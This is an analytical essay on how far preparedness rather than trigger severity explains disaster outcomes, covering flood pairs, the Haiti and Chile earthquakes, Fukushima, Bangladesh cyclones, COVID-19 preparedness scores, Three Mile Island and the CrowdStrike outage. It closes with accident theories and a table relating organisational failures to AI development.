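Protection can also increase exposure. A levee keeps out small floods, so the land behind it stays dry for years and looks safe to build on. When a flood comes over the top, it reaches more homes than it would have without the levee. This is the levee effect, for which Kreibich and colleagues cite a 1945 book by the American geographer Gilbert White. Reservoirs can have a similar effect by encouraging farming that depends on their water.

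Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses once every ten years, or 100 houses a year on average. A new levee stops everything except a once-in-a-century flood, which lowers the average to 10 houses a year. If the town then grows to 5,000 houses, the average rises to 50. That is still half the original average, but the worst flood now ruins 5,000 houses at once instead of 1,000. The average would exceed its original level only if the town grew beyond 10,000 houses.

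New Orleans is the usual example of levees encouraging people to build on the land they protect. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress authorised a larger system of levees, and developers built suburbs on low, drained land behind them. Hurricane Katrina breached the levees in 2005. Such histories fit the theory but do not prove it, because governments also build levees where they expect a city to grow, and many of the houses might have been built anyway. A better test would compare development on protected land with development on similar unprotected land nearby, before and after the levee was built.

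The 45 pairs provide little evidence about whether people tend to move into areas at risk. Among the floods, the most common change in exposure was a small decrease, which does not suggest that they do. But exposure in this study depends on how far the water spread as well as on how many people had moved in, and the events in many pairs are too close together in time for a town to have grown much.

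After a flood in Vietnam's Mekong delta in 2000, the authorities moved 200,000 households to protected ground and people built many new dikes. The next major flood, in 2011, affected 88 per cent fewer people, according to Kreibich, Di Baldassarre and colleagues in *Adaptation to flood risk*. However, the dikes also confined the river, which made the water higher and faster, and many of them failed. The dikes therefore made the hazard worse for people living behind weak stretches.

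### Pairs chosen because the outcomes differed

*Adaptation to flood risk* (2017) compared eight pairs of floods. In every pair, the later flood did less damage, and the decrease was associated mainly with large reductions in vulnerability. Kreibich and colleagues therefore called lower vulnerability the key to successful adaptation. Five years later, when many of the same researchers studied 45 pairs, vulnerability no longer stood out from hazard and exposure.

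How the researchers chose the pairs can explain much of the change. For the earlier study, they deliberately collected success stories, in which a society had taken effective measures and the later flood did much less damage. In nearly all eight pairs, the rainfall and the state of the ground were similar in both floods or slightly milder in the later one. If the floods are about equal and the damage falls sharply, the fall must be due mainly to exposure and vulnerability. The sample left out towns that prepared and suffered just as badly. The method suits the researchers' question of how societies succeed, but it cannot show how often preparation succeeds or how its effect compares with that of the flood's size.

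For the larger collection, Kreibich, Schröter and colleagues asked for varied and contrasting cases and found contributors through conference talks and personal contacts (*Panta Rhei benchmark dataset*, 2023). The sample is still far from random. Europe supplied 22 of the pairs and Africa two, and a storm that did no damage because the town was prepared is unlikely to have a detailed report.

The best-known comparisons in the field have this problem in a stronger form, since people remember them because the outcomes were so different.

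### Haiti and Chile, 2010

In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti, and six weeks later one of magnitude 8.8 struck Chile. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy but killed far fewer people. *Lessons from Haiti and Chile and How to Prepare for Future Disasters* (Olson, 2018) gives early figures of at least 200,000 deaths in Haiti and fewer than 500 in Chile. Later counts for Chile are slightly above 500.

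Olson attributes the contrast to development and governance. Chile had strict seismic building codes and followed them. Haiti had no real codes, and its capital, Port-au-Prince, had grown from under 800,000 people in 1982 to at least 2.5 million, many of them in dangerous buildings. In a 2009 index of perceived corruption, Chile ranked 25th of 180 countries and Haiti 168th.

The death toll from Haiti's earthquake is disputed. The prime minister raised the official figure to 316,000 without citing new research, according to canada-haiti.ca's *Schuller-Schwartz exchange on aid and reconstruction in Haiti following the earthquake*. A draft report for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) put the toll at 46,000 to 85,000, according to KFF's *USAID Report Questions Haitian Quake Death Toll*. A senior USAID official objected that the survey lacked a representative sample and left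 out badly damaged rural areas, according to KFF Health News' *Flaws Identified In U.S. Haiti Quake Death Toll Report, USAID Official Says*. Schwartz, the report's lead author, replied in *Earthquake in Haiti* that the agency's Haiti office had never repudiated the findings and had said only that it commissioned the report to study rubble and damaged buildings, not to count deaths.

Haiti's death toll is disputed, but even the lowest estimate is around 90 times Chile's toll of about 500. The official figure is over 600 times Chile's.

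The shaking where people lived differed much less between the two earthquakes than their magnitudes suggest, and it may have been worse in Port-au-Prince. The Haitian earthquake began only about 13 km below the surface and some 25 km from the centre of Port-au-Prince. The Chilean one began deeper, at an estimated 20 to 35 km, and off the coast. Its epicentre was 200 miles (about 320 km) from the capital, Santiago, and Olson warns that Chile will probably face harder tests. But distance from the epicentre overstates how far Chileans were from danger, because the fault broke along roughly 500 km. The city of Concepción, about 100 km from the epicentre, was close to the broken section and shook hard.

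A second Haitian earthquake suggests how much location matters. In August 2021, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the country's south-western peninsula, far from the capital, and killed about 2,200 people. Haiti's institutions were no stronger than in 2010, so the toll was much lower mainly because fewer people lived near the fault. If the comparison with Chile had used this earthquake instead, the ratio of deaths would have been about 4 to 1.

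Better construction seems to explain a good part of the difference in outcomes between the 2010 earthquakes in Chile and Haiti, since Concepción shook hard and most of its buildings stayed standing. But the two cases also differed in wealth, population near the fault and the depth of the earthquake, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

A large trigger event can also destroy preparedness. Vision of Humanity's *Disaster Recovery Comparison* reports that the Haitian earthquake killed or injured about a fifth of federal employees and destroyed a quarter of government buildings, damaging the institutions that should have responded to it. The article wrongly places Haiti on the Pacific "Ring of Fire", so its figures may also be unreliable.

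### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami into several nuclear power stations. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the external power supply, and the wave flooded the emergency generators and switchgear. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Onagawa, a coastal plant further north, was closer to the epicentre, but its three reactors shut down safely and local residents took shelter there.

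The triggers at the Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plants were much more alike than those in Haiti and Chile. The same earthquake struck both plants, and the tsunami was about 13 metres high at Onagawa and 14 to 15 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The main difference was the height of the ground. Tohoku Electric had built Onagawa at 14.8 metres above sea level, although its early estimate of the likely tsunami was only about 3 metres. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had cut down a high bluff and put the four worst-hit reactors at 10 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but by 2011 the company had not built defences against one.

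A safeguard decision made decades earlier therefore made the difference between a safe shutdown and a meltdown. The margin at Onagawa was thin, however. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, leaving the plant less than a metre above the wave, and water still entered the basement of one reactor building through an opening on the seaward side. One of the plant's external power lines also survived. A somewhat larger tsunami could have put Onagawa in the same position as Fukushima Daiichi, and the plant would then be a poor example of preparedness.

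People usually compare these two plants because one of them failed, but a third plant complicates the comparison. Fukushima Daini, about 12 km south of Daiichi, also belonged to TEPCO. It kept one external power line and faced a lower wave over most of the site, but it lost cooling at three of its four reactors. Workers laid about 9 km of cable by hand to restore cooling and prevented a meltdown. A poor safety culture at TEPCO may help explain the disaster at Daiichi, but it cannot explain the difference between the two TEPCO plants, which depended on the site, the surviving power line and the response.

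### Cyclones in Bangladesh, 1970, 1991 and 2007

A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Another in April 1991 killed about 140,000. Cyclone Sidr, in November 2007, killed about 3,400 according to the official count, although the population had roughly doubled since 1970. All three were very severe storms, and the winds in 1991 and 2007 were probably at least as strong as in 1970.

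After the 1970 disaster, the government and the Red Crescent created a network of volunteers to pass on warnings and help people leave. Shelters came more slowly. In 1991 the whole coast had only a few hundred, so many people who received a warning had nowhere safe to go. By 2007 there were far more shelters and volunteers, and about three million people moved out of the storm's path.

Most cyclone deaths in Bangladesh come from drowning in the storm surge, the sea water that the wind drives ashore, and wind speed is a poor guide to its depth. In 1970 the surge hit crowded, low-lying islands at night, near high tide, and may have reached 10 metres in places. The 1991 surge also came at night and was about 6 metres. Sidr's surge in 2007 was only slightly lower at its worst, but it did not coincide with high tide, and part of the storm crossed the Sundarbans, a large, sparsely populated mangrove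 forest that weakened it. The trigger was therefore milder in 2007 in the places where most people were. That alone is unlikely to have reduced deaths by a factor of 40, but the location and the tide explain some of the fall.

River floods in Bangladesh offer a partial check, because they do not depend on tides or mangroves. Kreibich and colleagues note that a flood in 1974 killed about 29,000 people, 40 times as many as one of similar magnitude in 2004. Over five decades, Bangladesh spent about $10 billion on reducing disaster risk. But incomes and education also improved, and the country had a famine in 1974, so it is hard to say how many of that year's deaths the flood caused.

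Observers picked these three cyclones because deaths fell so far, but the storms were also among the most destructive in the country's history, so they were not chosen only for their lower death tolls. A fairer test would include every severe cyclone since 1970, accounting for the depth of the surge and the number of people exposed to it. Even then, the effect of warnings and shelters would be hard to separate from that of rising incomes.

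## Preparedness scores tested by COVID-19

Researchers usually judge how well a place had prepared after they know how badly it suffered. The COVID-19 pandemic is a rare exception, because analysts had scored nearly every country's preparedness for an outbreak by October 2019 and so could not have adjusted the scores to fit the outcome. By July 2020 the virus had reached more than 200 countries and territories.

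The pandemic can show whether the scores predict harm, but not whether preparedness matters more than the severity of the trigger event, because every country faced the same pathogen. The trigger still wasn't identical everywhere, since the virus reached some countries months later than others and later variants spread faster than the original.

### The two scores

The better-known score is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions that analysts answered from public sources. The questions cover six categories: outbreak prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning a country's political, social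 and economic conditions. The average score in 2019 was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which outside experts check a country's abilities in 19 technical areas. Participation is voluntary, and 96 countries had a score when *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared the JEE with the Global Health Security Index. The WHO designed the JEE to help countries track their own progress, not to rank them, but the two scores still agree closely, with a correlation of 0.82.

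The United States came first in the preparedness ranking, but two years later it had the highest COVID-19 death toll in the world, at more than 700,000 (Patel and Sridhar, 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*). Deaths per head are more informative for comparing countries, because the United States has a very large population.

### Early results

Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, although they had expected fewer. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Neither score significantly predicted deaths per million in regressions that included the share of people aged 65 and over. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths per million.

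They also tested whether better-prepared countries found their first case sooner. Among the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February 2020, the timing depended mainly on how many infected travellers had probably flown in from China, and the scores added little. This is a weak test of detection, because nobody knows when the first infected traveller reached each country.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) lists six studies from March to October 2020, including the one by Haider and colleagues, that all found worse COVID-19 results in countries with higher scores. They reported modest correlations, between 0.31 and 0.41.

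Other researchers used excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. If 90,000 deaths are expected in a year and 99,000 people die, the excess is 9,000 deaths, or 10 per cent. The measure includes undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths and deaths among people who could not get a hospital bed. It can be negative if restrictions prevent more deaths than the virus causes.

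*Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor* (Keim and Lovallo, 2021) compared excess mortality in the 50 US states and Puerto Rico from March to August 2020 with a separate American preparedness score from 2019. It found no significant association for the overall score or any of its six parts. Differences in how governments count deaths are less likely to explain this result, since the states record deaths in similar ways. But six months was too short for the virus to hit every state equally hard, and Keim and Lovallo note that their study does not rule out an association.

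### The reversal in Europe

The early pattern did not last in Europe. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries, which he chose because they are close together, have populations of roughly similar ages and keep fairly reliable records. The table shows how the GHS Index correlated with their cumulative COVID-19 deaths per head.

| Date | Correlation with deaths per head |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
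| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Later waves hit different countries from the first. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended until somebody attacks in force. The death rates used in studies from the first months therefore partly reflected where the virus had arrived first.

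A correlation from 20 countries is imprecise, and the true value for July 2021 could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.8 and −0.1. GDP per head also predicted excess mortality as well as the GHS Index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69 respectively in July 2021.

### Uncounted deaths and older populations

Most of the early studies relied on government-reported deaths, but many governments missed most of the COVID-19 deaths in their countries. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided each country's reported deaths by an estimate of its true total. By the end of 2021, governments had reported 39 per cent of estimated deaths worldwide, 75 per cent in high-income countries and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

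Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose the virus kills 200 people per 100,000 in each of two countries. If the well-prepared country records 75 per cent of its deaths and the other records 9 per cent, they will report 150 and 18 deaths per 100,000. Preparedness will then seem to raise the death rate about eightfold.

Better-prepared countries counted deaths more completely. Among countries with the same income, those with a GHS score 10 per cent higher (about 5 points for a country with an average score) had death counts that were 10.6 per cent more complete. The link was strongest in poorer countries and absent in high-income ones, so under-counting probably explains little of the early result in Goldschmidt's European sample.

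Age biases the comparison in the same direction. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and about 80 per cent of people who died of COVID-19 were 60 or older. Ledesma and colleagues corrected for the two problems one after the other. The table shows the difference in death rate associated with a 10 per cent higher GHS score, holding income constant, 100 and 300 days after a country's first reported case.

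| Measure of deaths | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | +3% | +9% |
| Estimated total deaths | −7% | −1% |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% |

Only the 16 per cent reduction is clearly different from zero. The confidence interval for the 10 per cent reduction runs from no difference to about 20 per cent fewer deaths.

These results depend heavily on the estimated death totals, which come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Where records are sparse, IHME predicts deaths from other characteristics of a country. If the GHS Index reflects the same characteristics, part of the association comes from IHME's model. When Ledesma and colleagues checked the ratio of excess deaths to reported deaths, they found the expected link with IHME's figures but not with estimates by the WHO or *The Economist*. Two of the researchers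 also have ties to the index. Jennifer Nuzzo helped write it, and Christopher Isaac works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, drew a more cautious conclusion from the first wave in 85 countries. They measured severity as the rate at which patients died relative to the rate at which they recovered. High scores at first seemed to go with more severe epidemics, but most of that link disappeared once they accounted for age and for how early the epidemic began. They still could not find that higher scores went with less severe epidemics, as would be expected if the index measured preparedness well. They argue that high-scoring countries, which had older populations and were hit earlier, should have had higher excess mortality than others but did not, perhaps because better medical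 care offset these disadvantages. That explanation is plausible, but they could not rule out others.

The corrections therefore undermine the claim that prepared countries fared worse. The evidence that these countries fared better is weaker because it depends on which estimate of total deaths researchers use.

### Comparing countries at the same level of development

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers excess mortality in 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was weak from 2022 onwards.

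Jang and colleagues then separated advanced economies from emerging ones. Within each group, the association was no longer statistically significant in most years. The pattern across all 59 countries came largely from the difference between the groups, since advanced economies had higher scores (an average of 58, compared with 47) and fewer excess deaths. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's broader capacity.

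Smaller groups also make a real effect harder to detect. Ledesma and colleagues split their countries into four income groups. In every group, countries with higher scores had fewer age-adjusted deaths before vaccines were widespread. A score 10 per cent higher was associated with 9 to 22 per cent fewer deaths, depending on the group. None of the four results was statistically significant by itself, but all were in the same direction, which suggests that the index may contain some information beyond income.

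For 2021, Jang and colleagues also entered all six categories of the index into one regression. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly associated with excess mortality. Rapid response and the health system, which are closer to what most people would call pandemic preparedness, added little. The categories overlap, so this ranking is approximate. They used the 2021 edition of the index, which reflects some changes countries made during the pandemic, and their sample included few poor countries.

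In 2020 and 2021, the typical emerging economy had about 10 per cent more deaths than expected, even after Jang and colleagues subtracted the reported COVID-19 deaths. They attribute this to disrupted health care and other strains. Markovic and colleagues think that most such deaths in the first wave were unrecorded COVID-19 cases, because a postponed check-up is unlikely to kill somebody within a few months. Their explanation implies that health systems failed mainly at diagnosis and record-keeping, whereas Jang and colleagues' explanation implies that they failed to treat people.

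### Trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) examined other factors as well as preparedness scores, using IHME's estimates for 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It analysed the infection rate separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. It adjusted both for conditions that a government cannot easily change, which included season, altitude and income for infections, and age for deaths. Age alone explained 47 per cent of the variation in fatality ratios.

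They then tested 28 indicators one at a time. Because so many tests would produce one or two false positives at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they required a p-value below 0.0018. Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was associated with infections or fatality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues found an association using estimates from the same institute, but they adjusted for fewer conditions, used a looser threshold and covered only the first 300 days. They suggest that preparedness may have helped mainly at the start, which could also explain the different results.

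Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness scores did. Rates were lower where more people trusted the government and one another, and where corruption was lower. Bollyky and colleagues calculated the effect of every country having at least as much trust as Denmark, which ranks higher than about three quarters of countries. Infections worldwide would have been 13 per cent lower with Denmark's trust in government and 40 per cent lower with its trust between people. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, as the study explicitly states, but the title of IHME's press release, *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), presents the causal claim as established.

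That assumption may be wrong. Some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when a badly managed outbreak could already have reduced trust. Low trust between people also tends to go with corruption and income inequality, and testing one indicator at a time cannot separate the effects of the three.

*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) avoids the timing problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, before the pandemic. It found lower COVID-19 mortality where trust had been higher. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, and saw little sign that authoritarian governments did better. People who trust the authorities and their neighbours may be more willing to isolate or accept a vaccine. Consistent with this, Bollyky and colleagues found that, among countries that could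 obtain enough doses, vaccination coverage was higher in those with high trust.

Trust affects how well preparations work, though it is not a form of preparedness. A government can buy tests and train contact tracers in advance, but these measures will achieve little if people refuse to be tested or to name their contacts.

### What a preparedness score measures

A preparedness score could measure a country's plans and resources on paper, the general capacity of its state, or its ability to act when an outbreak begins. The GHS Index measures the first most directly, because analysts compiled it from published information. They could credit a country for a plan its leaders would never use or miss abilities that nobody had written down.

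The index predicts deaths best as a measure of general state capacity, which would explain why GDP per head predicted them equally well in Europe. A WHO ranking of health systems from 2000, which had no indicator for outbreaks, was almost as good as the GHS Index at predicting the share of confirmed cases that died. The risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness and inequality, was also the best predictor within the index. Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10 per cent higher score in that category was associated with 16 per cent fewer age-adjusted deaths after 300 days, compared with 1 per cent fewer for the health system category.

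The ability to act is much harder to score in advance. Goldschmidt argues that a predictive index would have to forecast a government's actions years ahead, which he thinks is close to impossible. He proposes instead that each country keep a realistic plan, practise it regularly, and judge its performance afterwards against what it could have achieved with its own resources.

Vietnam ranked only 50th on the GHS Index, with 49.1 points, but it had reported no COVID-19 deaths by 1 July 2020. It prepared its laboratories before its first case, then tested, traced and isolated people quickly. Haider and colleagues suggest that its experience with earlier epidemics helped. In 2021 the more contagious delta variant reached Vietnam, and by September the country had more than 13,000 new cases a day despite one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. Its institutions had changed little in a year,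 so the variant is the most likely reason for the different outcome, though people may also have grown tired of the restrictions.

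## Accident investigations and theories of how small failures grow

A score for a whole country is too coarse to show which precaution mattered at which moment. Accident investigators follow one event minute by minute, usually with access to equipment logs and the people involved, and can often say where a different test or valve position would have changed the outcome. The method's weakness is that investigators mostly study events that went badly.

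### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to release the pressure and then stuck open.

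The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page by the local campaign group TMIA. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of its capacity.

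No instrument at Three Mile Island measured the water level around the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators judged the level from a connected tank, the pressurizer, which looked full enough. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they cut back the emergency cooling water because it threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, and they turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

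Before a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in 1979, the same failure had happened nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and none of those events melted a core. In one of them, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the pressurizer level also rose and the operators also cut back the emergency water. But they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had much less heat to remove because it was running at only 9 per cent of full power, while Three Mile Island was close to full power. The better outcome at Davis-Besse therefore came partly from a faster response and partly from a milder trigger. The President's Commission on the 1979 accident found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events.

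The operators' first response did the reactor more harm than good. The emergency pumps would probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running. TMIA lists three changes, any of which would have kept the accident small: the valve closing as designed, the operators closing the backup valve, or the operators leaving the emergency pumps on. The first concerns the trigger and the other two the response.

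The reactor was severely damaged and about 2 million people lived in the surrounding area, but the containment, a thick concrete building around the reactor, protected them without anybody in the control room having to understand what was happening. It held even when hydrogen burned inside it that afternoon. People in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC says that the release had no detectable health effects. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as is commonly assumed, the total dose would cause about one fatal cancer, far too few for any study to detect.

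### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software runs deep inside the Windows operating system and detects attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed their computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services.

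The trigger was a counting error. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a template for detecting attacks defined 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every file had a wildcard (a symbol that accepts anything) in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new entries on 19 July required a specific value in that field, which made the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

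CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the error.

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Building the software | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test entry accepted any value |
| Four earlier releases, March–April | None of them used the 21st field |
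| Validation of the new file | The validator assumed that the software would supply 21 values |
| Falcon on the customer's computer | It did not check whether the 21st value existed |

A staged rollout would have limited the exposure. CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it did not stage the release of configuration files of this kind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited for reports, the same error would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

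Withdrawing the file protected computers that were not yet online but did not repair those that had crashed. Technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand. About 99 per cent of Falcon installations on Windows were online again by 29 July.

The harm varied widely among organisations that received the same file. American Airlines had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 mainline flights the next day, whereas Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days (Travel Weekly, *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*). United cancelled nearly 1,500 (Fortune, 2024). Delta's failure disrupted the plans of 1.3 million customers (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

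Delta's slow recovery does not prove that it responded badly. The airline said that 60 per cent of its most important applications ran on Windows, including the backup systems, and that it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, more than any other airline. So it was probably also more exposed than other airlines. However, Delta has a reason to emphasise the size of the task, because it is suing CrowdStrike for more than $500 million.

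Financial firms in Britain fared better. *CrowdStrike outage*, by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports minimal harm to consumers. Firms that had mapped their most important services knew which to restore first, and firms that had rehearsed severe scenarios also benefited. This is useful evidence that preparedness matters, but the FCA gives no figures and is judging the effect of its own rules.

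Less is known about the harm to patients. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to find disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of the services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, and measurements from outside a hospital cannot show whether a patient's treatment suffered.

### Layered defences and common causes

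James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes with an immediate effect, such as turning off a pump. Reason called the others latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier and that have no effect until something else goes wrong. The missing 21st value was a latent condition from February to July 2024.

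On this view, the harm depends on the number and quality of the layers of defense. A small trigger can cause a disaster if it gets past all of them, while one solid layer can stop a large trigger before it does any harm.

Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 1 event in 1,000. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a single underlying fault disables all three at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The share of events that gets through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 1 in 20, roughly 51 times the share when failures are independent.

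| Safeguards | Common cause | Events that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each failing 10% of the time | None | 0.1% |
| Three, each failing 10% of the time | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four, each failing 10% of the time | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three, each failing 5% of the time | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three, each failing 10% of the time | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The first column gives failure rates without a common cause. Once a common cause exists, adding a fourth safeguard or halving each safeguard's own failure rate barely reduces the number of events that get through, while halving the common cause's probability nearly halves it.

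CrowdStrike's automated tests, stress test and four earlier releases all had a wildcard in the same field, so they were bound to miss the same fault even though they looked like separate layers of protection. Delta's backups ran on the same operating system as the systems they were meant to replace. At Three Mile Island, three emergency pumps started when the main feedwater failed, but workers had left the valves on both of their supply lines closed after maintenance, and the operators didn't open them for eight minutes.

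A severe trigger can also be the common cause that makes several safeguards fail together, as the tsunami was at Fukushima Daiichi. If an organisation's safeguards fail independently in small events but together in large ones, its record in small events will make it look much safer than it is. The size of the trigger will then matter most in the rare cases that do the most harm.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

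The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding more layers would solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he developed from his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot see or anticipate, and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly with little slack. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait until next week.

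Perrow's theory implies a limit to what preparedness can do. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures that everybody follows immediately. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled cannot fully meet both needs. Safeguards also add parts that can fail. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island and the security software that crashed 8.5 million computers were both safeguards. The remedy is to simplify the system, build in slack or, in the worst cases, do without the technology.

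The two accidents support Perrow's claim about coupling better than his claim about complexity. CrowdStrike's file reached customers too quickly for anyone to stop it, but the error was simple, and a test with a specific value in each field would have found it. The instruments at Three Mile Island did confuse the operators in the way Perrow described, but the same confusion had occurred at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have anticipated it. The theory is also hard to test because complexity and coupling have no agreed units, and a complex system that has had no accidents may still have one.

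In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies that ran dangerous operations with few serious accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the habits that research on these "high-reliability organisations" associates with safety. The organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, let people check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find somebody to blame.

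If these habits cause the good record, preparedness can overcome even complexity and tight coupling. But the researchers picked only successes, as Kreibich and colleagues did for their eight pairs of floods. Carriers and control towers also repeat the same operations thousands of times a year, which gives them practice that an organisation facing a rare event lacks.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons, none of which had ever detonated by accident. He found several close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to take off before an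 officer stopped them.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Operators, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers. Each keeps some process within safe limits and needs accurate information about the state of that process. An accident can happen even when no part has broken, if a controller responds correctly to information that is wrong.

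This explains both accidents well. The light at Three Mile Island worked as designed, but it showed whether the valve had power instead of whether it was open. CrowdStrike's validator correctly checked the new file against software with 21 values, but the real software had 20. At the level above, Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC knew about Davis-Besse but did not give clear instructions to the operators who needed them. More safeguards would not have helped if they had relied on the same wrong information.

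Analysts who use Leveson's approach look for which limit nobody enforced and why, rather than ranking the trigger against preparedness. The answer is often useful, but almost any accident can be described as a control failure if the analyst defines the system broadly enough, so explaining past accidents is weak support for the theory. A better test is whether analysts who use it find hazards before they cause accidents. Engineers have begun to apply her hazard analysis method to AI.

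Kroll and colleagues extend this view to the organisations that build AI. They list six organisational failures that have preceded disasters and that they also see in AI development.

| Organisational failure | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger space shuttle | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
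| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Trial versions become infrastructure |
| Suppression of bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Trust in safe components | Chernobyl | Filters replace oversight of the whole system |
| Responsibility pushed downwards | Uber's self-driving car | Users who review outputs take the blame for errors |

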